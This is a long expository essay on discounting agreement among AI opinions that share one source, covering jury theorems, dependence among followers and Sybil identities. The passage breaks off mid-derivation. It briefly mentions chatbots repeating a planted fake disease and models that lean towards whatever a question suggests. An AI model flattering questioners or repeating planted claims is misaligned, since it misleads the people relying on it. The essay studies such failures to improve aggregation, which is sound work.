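# How to discount AI opinions that look independent but share one source

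## What counting agreeing voices assumes

Opinion aggregation means combining several opinions into one answer or one level of confidence. It has become routine in artificial intelligence because a further opinion from a language model costs very little. A program can ask one model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. It can also ask several models to grade a piece of work and adopt the majority's grade. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, trace the logic of both practices to a 1785 theorem about juries. Majority voting is also the usual last step in systems where several AI agents work on one problem, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. The person, rule or program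 that combines the opinions is called the aggregator. A voice is one opinion as the aggregator receives it, whatever account, agent or model produced it.

Suppose an aggregator puts a yes-or-no question to nine accounts, and six answer yes and three answer no. Each account is right 70% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If all nine accounts are independent, the probability that yes is correct is 0.927. If the six yes accounts are exact copies of one another and the three no accounts are independent, the probability is 0.155, and the aggregator should answer no. The answers are identical in both cases, so the aggregator can't tell from them alone which probability to use.

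### Odds and updating

Both figures come from the same calculation, which is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 to win has a 7/12 probability of winning and a 5/12 probability of losing. The probability of a claim is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

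Bayesian updating multiplies the old odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A voice that is right 70% of the time says yes with probability 0.7 when yes is correct and 0.3 when no is correct. One yes therefore multiplies the odds for yes by 7/3, and one no multiplies them by 3/7.

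With nothing favouring either answer, the odds start at 1. Nine independent voices contribute nine separate factors:

(7/3)^6 × (3/7)^3 = (7/3)^3 ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of 0.927. The three no votes cancel three of the yes votes, so these odds come entirely from the three remaining yes votes.

Now let the six yes accounts be copies of one voice, with the three no voices still independent of it and of each other. Once the first account has answered yes, the other five are certain to follow, whether yes is correct or not. Six yeses in a row then have probability 0.7 if yes is correct and 0.3 if it is not, so the whole block is worth a single factor of 7/3. Under independence the same block was worth (7/3)^6, or about 161. The odds become:

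(7/3) × (3/7)^3 = (3/7)^2 ≈ 0.18

That is a probability of 0.155 for yes. One voice has said yes and three have said no.

The calculation also assumes that yes and no start out equally likely, and that each voice is right 70% of the time *whichever* answer is correct. If yes had only a 10% chance before anyone answered, the same six-to-three split from nine independent voices would raise it to about 59%, rather than 93%. The second assumption fails if the voices lean towards yes, for example if they are right 90% of the time when the answer is yes and 50% of the time when it is no. Their accuracy still averages 70% over an even mix of questions, but a yes from such a voice is weak evidence (a factor of 1.8) and a no is strong evidence (a factor of 5 the other way). From an even starting point, six yeses and three noes, all independent, then leave yes with a probability of only 21%. A model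 that tends to agree with whatever the question suggests could lean towards yes in this way without any copying.

### Conditional independence

Multiplying nine factors is valid only if the voices are conditionally independent, meaning that an aggregator who already knew the true answer could not predict one voice's opinion any better by learning another's.

Suppose two voices, A and B, are each right 70% of the time, and both answer 100 questions whose correct answer is yes. A says yes to 70 of them. If the voices are conditionally independent, B says yes to about 49 of those 70 and about 21 of the 30 that A got wrong. Both are 70%, so A's answer doesn't help predict B's. If B copies A, B says yes to all 70 and none of the 30.

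Conditionally independent voices can still agree often, because they may all be right. A and B in the independent case give the same answer to 58 of the 100 questions. Two independent voices that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82, and both are correct on 81 of those. But two dependent voices that are each right only 70% of the time can also agree on 82, by being right together on 61 and wrong together on 21. An observer who sees only how often each pair agrees cannot tell these last two pairs apart. The dependence shows in the shared errors, because the last pair makes 21 and independent voices with the same accuracy would make nine.

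Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two matching reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the second report is independent of the first, the probability that their shared answer is correct is 0.845. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability is 0.70, the same as with one report.

Keeping the voices apart does not make them independent. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to one another cannot influence each other's votes, but they will tend to go wrong together if they have all listened to the same convincing liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several such common causes, including shared witness reports, shared concepts and methods, and even heat or noise in the room. Running AI agents in separate sessions prevents them from reading each other's answers but leaves every common cause in place.

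### Condorcet's jury theorem

The formal case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. His theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct, and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Competence means that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. Independence, in the usual modern version, means that the votes are conditionally independent given which alternative is correct. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, which avoid ties), just as more tosses of a weighted coin make it more likely that the favoured side comes up more often.

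For a group of n voters the probability of a correct majority is a sum over every number h of correct votes that is more than half of n:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h)

C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick which h of the n voters are right. If p is 0.7, one voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is right 90% of the time.

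That 90% and the 92.7% of the worked example answer different questions, a distinction that List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, draws with care. The theorem concerns how often a majority of nine will be right, before anyone has voted. An aggregator with the votes in hand needs the probability that this particular majority is right, given how the votes fell. For nine independent voices at 70%, with neither answer favoured beforehand, the two fit together like this:

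| Split | How often it occurs | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 4% | 0.9995 |
| 8–1 | 16% | 0.997 |
| 7–2 | 27% | 0.986 |
| 6–3 | 29% | 0.927 |
| 5–4 | 25% | 0.700 |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each split occurs, is 0.90, but a five-to-four majority is no more likely to be right than a single voice. Narrow majorities are also less reliable than the average on panels of even size. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that fourteen independent advisers at 70% accuracy produce a correct majority with probability 0.938, but that if the vote is eight to six, the probability that the majority is right falls to 0.845.

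That 0.845 is also the value Bara obtains for two independent reports that agree. The two match because the likelihood ratio is (p/(1 − p))^(h − k) when h voices favour an answer and k oppose it. For a given p, only the margin matters, not the size of the panel. List points out that a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is fourteen rather than twelve. The mathematics is sound, but it relies on independence far more heavily in the larger group. If fifteen of the 507 are copies of one voter, they count once, the majority shrinks to 493, and the vote is a tie.

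The theorem is now also used to argue for panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives the intuition that models from different providers, with different training data, should make different errors, which a majority vote should then cancel out. The theorem cannot show whether the errors do differ, so this has to be measured.

### One controller, one model, one evidence root

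A shared source is anything other than the truth that makes several voices tend to agree, and the voices that share it form a group. In AI outputs, it usually takes one of three forms, which need different remedies.

A single person or organisation may control many accounts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz examined its exposed database and found about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple loop. Identities that one party creates or controls so that others count it many times are called Sybil identities. Ownership alone does not prove that an owner dictated what the agents posted, so the ratio indicates the opportunity for false agreement but not how much occurred.

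One party can make several AI accounts appear to agree independently without running them all on the same model. On Moltbook, people could post by hand under an agent's name. Someone could also run six accounts on six companies' models, give each a different set of documents, and publish only the answers they want. The published answers would still reflect one party's choice, even though the accounts shared no model or documents.

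Self-consistency is the clearest case of votes that aren't independent, since they all come from the same model. Agents with different names and instructions may be little more independent, because they often share training data, biases and prompt wording, as Yang and colleagues point out. In one of their experiments, three agents with different reasoning configurations answered questions from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. All three gave the same answer to 40% of the questions, and that unanimous answer matched the answer key only 38% of the time. Agents that erred independently would seldom give the same wrong answer to an open-ended question. However, strict scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong, and the agents were working from the same passages, so their shared training can't fully explain the shared errors.

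Users of the same model may have nothing else in common. Two banks that have never dealt with each other might ask it whether a firm will default, each supplying its own payment records. The shared model may do little harm in that case. Bara had one small model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short memos, with sixteen reports per company, each based on a separate memo. An aggregator that treated the reports as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 92.7% of the time, the same rate as an aggregator that accounted for which memo each report came from. Because the companies were invented, the model could not have learned anything about them in training. When a model answers from memory, every copy relies on the same evidence from training.

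An **evidence root** is an original observation or document that one or more reports derive from. Bara's example is three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has seen payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three have written detailed and quite different arguments from the same credit-rating report, so their three predictions have only one root.

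Chatbots from rival companies can be in the same position as those second analysts. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* recounts how a researcher invented a skin condition, bixonimania, and planted a few texts about it to see what AI systems would do with them. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Someone who checked one chatbot against another would have found confirmation. The chatbots came from three companies, and no one party controlled them, but the disease existed only in the planted texts.

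Finding separate roots is reassuring, but Bara warns that they do not guarantee conditional independence. Two datasets may sample the same population, and two documents may both rely on an earlier one that neither mentions.

The six yes accounts in the nine-voice example could agree because of any of these sources. If a controller scripts all six, they are exact copies, which gives the figure of 0.155. Six runs of one model, or six readings of one document, are usually less correlated than that, because runs vary and a second reading can pick up something the first one missed. When the correlation is partial, yes becomes the better answer only if the six together carry more weight than the three independent voices against them.

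## Deciding whether a repeated opinion is further evidence

Most repeated opinions fall somewhere between exact copies and fully independent judgments. Philosophers have debated since 2001 whether someone who cannot judge a question alone should be swayed by how many people take each side. Much of the dispute is about what a second person would have said if the first had been wrong.

### The guru and his followers

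*Experts* (Goldman 2001) argues that a novice who can't check two experts' conflicting claims can't always decide between them by counting how many other experts agree with each. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and only because he believes it. Similarly, someone who hears a rumour from a fourth person learns nothing more about its truth if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

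Goldman argues that a guru's followers add nothing to his opinions, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is because they hold the same ones. He finds the mistake of counting followers because they are reliable in a model by Lehrer and Wagner (1981), which gives positive weight to anyone who does better than chance. In that model, every clone of a leader moves the listener further towards the leader's view.

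Goldman's argument uses the likelihood ratio. Suppose a leader asserts a claim and a follower then asserts it too. Let a be the probability that the follower repeats the leader's claim if it is true, and b the probability that the follower repeats it if it is false. If the leader is right 70% of the time, both of them assert a true answer with probability 0.7 × a and a false one with probability 0.3 × b. Their agreement multiplies the odds by

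(0.7 × a) / (0.3 × b) = (7/3) × (a/b)

The leader's opinion multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the follower's agreement multiplies them by a/b. A different leader would change the first factor, but the follower's would still be a/b. The follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged only when a = b.

A blind follower repeats everything, so a and b are both 1. Goldman's result also covers people who follow the leader only 80% or 40% of the time, if they are just as likely to follow the leader's opinion when it is false as when it is true. He calls anyone who meets that condition a *non-discriminating reflector*. A follower adds evidence only if they are more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one.

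The table applies the formula to a leader who is right 70% of the time, with yes and no equally likely beforehand.

| Second voice | a | b | Factor a/b | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Repeats 40% of claims, true or false | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Catches half of the leader's errors | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Independent voice, right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.845 |
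| Catches 90% of the leader's errors | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Repeats false claims more readily | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

A follower who starts from the leader's answer and checks it well adds more evidence than an independent judge of modest accuracy. Agreement can also count *against* a claim, as in the last row. This could happen with gossip if people are more tempted to repeat false stories than true ones.

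Goldman describes two ways a can exceed b. The second person may reach the belief independently of the first, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or the second person may get the belief from the first but examine it critically, hearing the reasons, thinking of objections the first never considered, and agreeing only after answering them.

He concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, partly because he assumes that they rely more heavily on their opinion leaders than the scientists do. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that opinions should be treated as independent unless there is evidence to the contrary, because we may presume that factors we know nothing about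 are irrelevant. This default might serve for experts whose connections are unknown, but it does not help an aggregator that knows its six agents run on the same model, because the shared model is evidence that their opinions are not independent.

### Followers who judge the leader

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, that opinions known to be wholly dependent on one another should count only once. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection that someone who follows another's opinion may be an expert on experts. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast because they know her record may have no skill at forecasting but still be good at choosing forecasters.

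The a/b calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an aggregator does not know whether a leader is good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time) and thinks the two equally likely. A follower has looked into the leader's record. This follower repeats 90% of what a good leader says and 30% of what a useless leader says, without checking any individual claim. Take 1,000 claims, half of them from each kind of leader:

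| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Made by good leaders | 450 | 50 |
| Made by useless leaders | 250 | 250 |
| Repeated by the follower | 480 | 120 |

A claim from an unknown leader is true 70% of the time, but a claim that the follower has repeated is true 80% of the time. Although the follower cannot tell true claims from false ones, it repeats good leaders more often, and true claims come more often from good leaders. It therefore repeats 69% of true claims (a = 0.69) and 40% of false ones (b = 0.40).

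So Coady is right that such followers add evidence, but Goldman's formula already gives them credit for it. For someone who does not know how good the leader is, these followers are more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, so they are not non-discriminating reflectors. According to Alves and Posselt, Coady also objects that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed when they should change with the evidence. But they do change. Once the aggregator has established that the leader is good, the probability that the follower repeats a claim is 90% whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence.

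Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. Barnett's 2019 reply, *Belief Dependence*, explains Lackey's position with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite one, and Chad copies Beth. Lackey calls Chad's dependence on Beth autonomous if he assesses her reliability, watches for evidence against her answer and compares it with what he already believes. In that case, Lackey argues, his copied answer does support Beth's, even if he has no other source. If he merely parrots Beth, his dependence is non-autonomous and his answer adds nothing. But Lackey attributes this to his irrationality, which means he is not Beth's equal as a judge, so she sees no need for a principle about dependence.

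Barnett answers with an example in which nobody repeats anyone else's opinion. One person can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of others can tell it from its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. When a chicken walks past, the lone observer judges it female and the millions judge it male. An outsider should be undecided, because one of the two methods has failed and nothing indicates which. Without the lone observer, the outsider should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, however many people have watched it strut.

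The strut-watchers' opinions count only once because, after the first of them has spoken, the rest are certain to say the same thing, whether or not it is true. Copying and irrationality don't explain this, since the watchers are rational and equally competent, and may not know one another. Opinions from copies of a model that always gives the same output for the same input count only once for the same reason.

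### Agreement that could have failed

Barnett's own test is whether the agreement was predictable. An opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the first opinion, and how both people worked, could have predicted the second with certainty. This test fits much of what Lackey says about checking. If Chad checks Beth's answers but never changes one, his agreement adds nothing. If he would catch half of her mistakes, his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is right, as in the third row of the first table. A verifying agent that approves everything sent to it also adds no evidence, however long its reports are.

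Barnett treats Chad's opinion of Beth in a similar way. If we do not know what Chad thinks of Beth, his decision to copy her shows that he trusts her, which is a reason to trust her more. If we already know that he trusts her, his copied answer adds nothing, and we would have the same evidence about Beth's answer if he had missed the exam.

A repeated opinion can add no evidence even when nobody can predict it with certainty. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die before answering. He writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and otherwise copies her. If Beth is right five times out of six, Chad is right 72% of the time, and nobody can be certain what he will write. His answer still adds no evidence for someone who has seen Beth's, because it depends only on her answer and the roll of the die. In the formula, a and b are both 5/6. Random variation between runs of a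 language model is likewise no sign that the runs contain separate evidence.

With many followers, each one's a and b must take into account every opinion already counted. Suppose ten followers each catch half of the errors of a leader who is right 70% of the time. If each follower catches errors independently of the others, their ten agreements multiply the odds that the leader is right by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the probability to 0.9996. If they all apply the same check and catch the same half, the first agreement doubles the odds and the other nine add nothing, so the probability rises only to 0.82. Ten verifying agents running on one model may be closer to the second case.

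A follower can also depend on a group rather than on one person. Barnett imagines a student, Dawn, who asks three reliable friends and adopts the majority's answer. If the friends err independently and each is right 90% of the time, Dawn is right 97% of the time. But someone who has already seen the three answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, an agent that summarises other agents' answers may be the most accurate in a system and still add no evidence beyond those answers.

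Persuasion is harder to judge. If Beth invents an argument and Chad finds it convincing, Barnett asks how likely Chad would have been to accept a good argument from her and how likely to accept a bad one. If Beth is so charismatic that he would have accepted either, his agreement adds little evidence. The same question applies to AI agents that debate until they agree.

When two sources tend to make mistakes on different questions, their agreement can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six but never make a mistake on the same question. Whenever they agree, they must be right, whereas two independent people with the same accuracy are right 96% of the time when they agree. Barnett concedes that such a guarantee is unrealistic, but milder versions may be common among people with complementary skills. This gives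 an aggregator a reason to add a second model that is strong where the first is weak.

A follower's decision not to repeat a claim is also evidence about whether it is true. Suppose 100 followers decide separately whether to repeat a claim, and each repeats a true claim with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.1. Each repetition doubles the odds that the claim is true, while each follower who stays silent multiplies them by 0.8/0.9. If only five of the 100 repeat the claim, the odds end up more than 2,000 times lower than before, because about 20 repetitions would be normal for a true claim and about 10 for a false one. An aggregator that finds five reposts cannot determine whether they are evidence for or against the claim without knowing how many accounts saw the post and didn't repeat it.

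According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, neither side in a related debate about disagreement had estimated how much dependence reduces a group's competence. For a single follower, an aggregator can estimate a and b from questions whose right answers it already knows. But the estimate of b uses only the questions the leader got wrong, and a leader who is right 90% of the time gets only ten in every hundred wrong. The estimate of b is therefore less certain than the estimate of a, and when b is low, a small error in it changes the ratio greatly.

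### Agreement among witnesses of unknown reliability

Agreement can also change an aggregator's opinion of the witnesses themselves. Bara cites Olsson (2002) and Bovens and Hartmann (2002) as studies of when agreement among witnesses, or among repeated instrument readings, is real corroboration. In *How to Expand your Beliefs in an Uncertain World*, Hartmann and Bovens address the similar problem of whether to add information from a new source to one's existing beliefs.

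An example shows the effect of not knowing how reliable the witnesses are. There are ten equally likely suspects for a theft. Each witness independently has a 50% chance of knowing who did it, and otherwise names a suspect at random. When one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.55. When a second witness also names Smith, it rises to 0.93. The probability that the first witness knew also rises, from 0.50 to 0.85, because two people guessing at random would match only one time in ten.

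If there are only two suspects, agreement is weaker evidence that the witnesses are reliable. A guesser matches the other witness half the time, so the probability that the first witness knew rises only to 0.60. Agreement on one answer out of many is therefore better evidence of reliability than agreement on a yes-or-no question, provided that wrong answers are spread across the options.

Suppose again that there are ten suspects, but a local rumour blames Smith, so witnesses who don't know who is guilty name him 60% of the time. If two witnesses name Smith, the chance that he is guilty is now only 44%. An aggregator that doesn't account for the rumour would still calculate 93%. AI models that have learned the same popular misconception can mislead an aggregator in this way.

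### What a report adds to those already admitted

Bara offers a general test, which applies to any number of reports. Let Θ (theta) be the true answer, R the reports that the aggregator has already admitted and Z a new report. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, which here measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about the true answer, on average, for someone who already knows R. It is zero only if no possible value of Z would change the probabilities the aggregator assigns after reading R. For a follower who either repeats the leader or does not, this means a must equal b both when the leader says yes and when the leader says no.

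Bara calls a report that adds no further evidence an *epistemic Sybil*. Such a report may come from a different agent, use different words and make a different argument, and no one has to intend to deceive. The definition does not explain how to detect these reports, and Bara proves that examining their content alone is not, in general, enough to identify them.

The measure counts the evidence from a voice's disagreement, which a/b leaves out. Suppose the leader is right 70% of the time, and the follower catches half of the leader's errors and never rejects a true answer. The follower's agreement is slightly weaker evidence than that of an independent voice with 70% accuracy (a factor of 2 against 2.33), but its disagreement proves the leader wrong. One bit of information is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers, and on average the follower supplies 0.31 bits and the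 independent voice 0.10.

The measure is an average, so a source that is useful overall can still give an opinion that adds nothing. In one of Barnett's examples, Beth writes down how confident she is in each answer. Chad copies the answers in which she is 90% confident, her maximum, and works out the rest himself. His agreement can add evidence only on the answers he works out himself. Barnett concludes that we should assess individual opinions rather than their sources.

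The result also depends on which reports the reader already has. A blurred photocopy adds nothing to the original, but the original may still help someone who has only the photocopy. Two reports can also add nothing separately but settle a question together. For example, if one says that a payment is due on the day an audit ends and another says that the audit ends on 3 March, a reader who knows nothing else about either date needs both to work out when the payment is due. Readers can avoid discarding both reports by applying Bara's definition to the whole collection.

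A further result limits what retelling can achieve. If E is some piece of evidence and Y is any set of reports produced from E alone, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

Together, the reports contain no more information about the answer than the evidence did. Further reports can still help until they reach that limit.

Suppose a document gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.8, and each agent that reads it misreports its answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. One agent's answer is right with probability 0.74. If three agents agree, their answer is right with probability 0.799, and more readers cannot raise that above 0.8. An aggregator that treated the three agents as independent sources with 74% accuracy would calculate 0.96.

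The limit holds only if the reports come from E alone. Bara points out that a language model can break this condition even when it is asked only to paraphrase. Its output depends on the input text, some randomness and its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If a report dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1684 and a model asked to reword it writes 1648, the correct year, the paraphrase contains information that the report did not.

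If such a model keeps 99% of the correct dates in the texts it rewords but only 60% of the wrong ones, the odds that a date is correct are multiplied by 1.65 when it survives the rewording. That is evidence, but ten paraphrases by the same model would draw on the same training, so the factor should not be applied ten times. Bara says that to certify that a paraphrase adds nothing, one must either assume that the model's parameters and randomness carry no further information about the answer or agree not to treat the model's own knowledge as evidence. A provenance record that lists only the documents an agent retrieved is therefore incomplete.

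A model's training can also lead it to introduce errors into a text. If a report correctly names a company's new chief executive, a model trained before the appointment may replace the name with the predecessor's. It would then keep outdated claims more often than correct ones, so b would exceed a, and an aggregator should become *less* confident in a name that the paraphrase leaves unchanged.

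## Predicting what a shared cause does to a majority vote

If 100,000 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, Condorcet's theorem gives their majority a 0.99999999987 probability of being right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who calculate this figure, think no real electorate is that reliable and blame the independence assumption. Other theorists have replaced that assumption with particular kinds of dependence. In some of their models, a large panel's majority is still almost certain to be right. In others, it is well short of certain, or even less likely to be right than a single member.

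### A common signal

Suppose every voter on a panel is right 70% of the time. On a random share c of the questions, all the voters repeat one shared signal, which is also right 70% of the time. The signal could be a web page that every voter sometimes retrieves and believes. On the remaining questions, they vote independently.

The error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. For two voters who are each right with probability p, it is

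ρ = [P(both right) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Independent voters are both right with probability p², so their correlation is 0. Voters who are always right or wrong together have a correlation of 1. In the common-signal model, two voters are both right with probability p when they repeat the signal and p² when they do not:

P(both right) = c × p + (1 − c) × p²

Subtracting p² leaves c × p(1 − p), so ρ = c. If the voters repeat the signal on 40% of questions, their error correlation is 0.4.

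The majority's accuracy comes from the same two cases. When all the voters repeat the signal, the majority is right with probability p. Otherwise it is right with the probability that Condorcet's formula gives for n independent voters, here called M(n):

P(majority correct) = c × p + (1 − c) × M(n)

For nine voters and c = 0.4, this is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.901, or about 0.82.

| Voters | Independent | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 |
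|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 78% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 97% | 88% |

With c = 0.4, the majority can be right on at most 88% of questions, however many voters there are, because on the other 12% all the voters repeat a wrong signal.

Under this model, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand and nine voters with c = 0.4 all say yes. The probability that yes is correct is only 0.72, because nearly all unanimous votes come from the shared signal. If eight say yes and one says no, the probability is 0.997, because the dissent proves that the panel was not repeating the signal. Few real sources are this all-or-nothing, so one dissenter seldom proves that. But an aggregator could still notice that the voters agree too often, even without knowing any of the right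 answers. Nine independent voters with 70% accuracy would be unanimous on only 4% of questions, and these nine are unanimous on 42%.

### Evidence that misleads everyone

Voters who use the same signal every time are much like a jury. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) point out that jurors observe a body of evidence, not the crime itself. That evidence may mislead all of them, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

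The model assumes that the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence and that, given this evidence, they interpret it independently. It also assumes that each juror is more likely than not to reach the conclusion an ideal observer would reach from the same evidence. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors, like adding agents who all read one document, corrects mistakes of interpretation but not a mistake in the source.

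This also limits what a verdict can prove. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. Even if ten million jurors vote unanimously to convict, the probability of guilt is only 0.90, so a court that required 0.95 could never convict on such evidence. Unanimity also adds nothing in a jury that large. If each juror interprets the evidence correctly 70% of the time, a 70% majority is enough to show which way the evidence points.

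### Easy and hard questions

Dietrich and Spiekermann extend the argument to every cause that voters share, including causes unrelated to evidence, such as the weather. They call the correct answer and all these shared causes together the *problem* the voters face. For a given problem, only causes private to each voter can still vary, so the votes are independent. But a voter who is right 70% of the time overall may be right far less often on a particular problem. They call a problem easy if each voter is more likely than not to get it right, and difficult if each is more likely to get it wrong.

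They prove that, as the panel grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of easy problems plus half the share of problems on which voters are right exactly half the time. This follows from the law of large numbers. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right on a problem, about 60% of a very large panel will be right, so the majority will be right too. With a 40% chance, the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

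The 88% limit of the common-signal model is an example of this. With c = 0.4, voters follow a correct signal on 28% of questions and judge for themselves on another 60%. Both sets are easy in this sense. On the remaining 12%, everyone repeats a wrong signal, so those questions are as difficult as possible.

Adding voters can also make a panel less accurate. In an example from the same work, each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 49% of the time on the difficult half. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a panel of 1,001 is right only 63% of the time, and a panel of 10,001 only 51%. This is because each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on the difficult problems, so a larger panel is more likely to reach a wrong majority on them.

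Dietrich and Spiekermann give a condition that rules this out. Problems with accuracy any given amount above one half must be at least as common as problems with accuracy the same amount below one half. For example, problems with 80% accuracy must be at least as common as problems with 20%. The common-signal model meets this condition. The 99% and 49% example does not, because it has problems with 49% accuracy but none with 51%.

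Discussion among voters usually makes their votes more alike, which counts against it in Condorcet's framework. Dietrich and Spiekermann instead judge discussion by whether it turns difficult problems into easy ones. If it does, a large panel becomes more accurate even though its members agree more often.

### Opinion leaders

The voters in the common-signal model all follow the signal at the same moment. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) presents a model in which each voter decides separately whether to follow an opinion leader. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule in this model: each voter copies the leader with a fixed probability π and otherwise votes on private judgment. The leader is exactly as accurate as the voters.

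This small change can restore Condorcet's conclusion. Suppose everyone is right 70% of the time and π is 0.2. When the leader is wrong, 80% of the voters judge for themselves and 70% of those are right, which makes 56% of the panel. A large panel therefore outvotes a wrong leader, and its majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. This holds as long as (1 − π) × 0.7 is greater than one half, which means π must be below about 0.29. Above that threshold, a wrong leader's followers and the voters who err on their own outnumber the rest, so a large panel is right only when its leader is, which is 70% of the time.

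Karge and colleagues prove a more general version, in which voters may differ in accuracy and choose among more than two options. The threshold then depends on Δ, which is how much more likely the average voter is to approve the correct option than any other. Whenever π is below Δ/(1 + Δ), the panel's chance of choosing the correct option approaches 1 as the panel grows. For two options and 70% accuracy, Δ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the threshold is again 0.29.

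Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that voters can defer to a leader and still be independent of one another. In his example the leader is right on 80 questions out of 100, and two voters, A and B, are each right on 60:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right (80 questions) | 26 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
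| Leader wrong (20 questions) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each voter agrees with the leader on 60 of the 100 questions, when chance would produce 56. The two voters are both right on 36 questions, the number expected from two independent voters with 60% accuracy. Estlund compares them with voters who do not defer and are right only 55% of the time. Deference can therefore make each voter more accurate without correlating the voters' errors.

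The voters must be good at choosing when to defer. If a leader is right 70% of the time, a voter who follows the leader on a random 70% of questions and votes the opposite way on the rest is right 58% of the time. Estlund calls this blind partial deference and shows that two voters who do it are not independent, except in special cases such as when the leader is infallible.

Estlund's example relies on a balance that large panels cannot maintain. A and B are each right on 62.5% of the questions that the leader gets right and 50% of those that the leader gets wrong. This shared pattern makes them more likely to err on the same questions. To offset it, when the leader is right, one must tend to be right where the other is wrong. Both are therefore right on only 26 of those questions, when chance would produce about 31. In a larger panel, every voter would have to offset all the others in this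 way. With Estlund's figures, at most 96 voters can be pairwise independent.

Estlund suggests that 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, might count as at least 9,980 independent voters. Those factions have about 500 members each, far too many for voters like A and B. If the members of a large faction vote independently once their leader's opinion is fixed, their majority is nearly certain to be right when the leader is right and no better than a coin toss when the leader is wrong, so it is right about 90% of the time.

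A good leader can do more damage to a majority vote than a poor one. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) shows that voters who have a leader may hold correlated beliefs, and that Condorcet's theorem can fail when the leader is reliable.

### The effective number of voices

These models describe how dependence arises, which an aggregator often does not know. A common shortcut is to use only the correlation between opinions to calculate how many independent opinions would be as informative as the panel.

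Score each voter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of the n scores is the share of the panel that is right. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρ × p(1 − p), by the definition of ρ above. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average:

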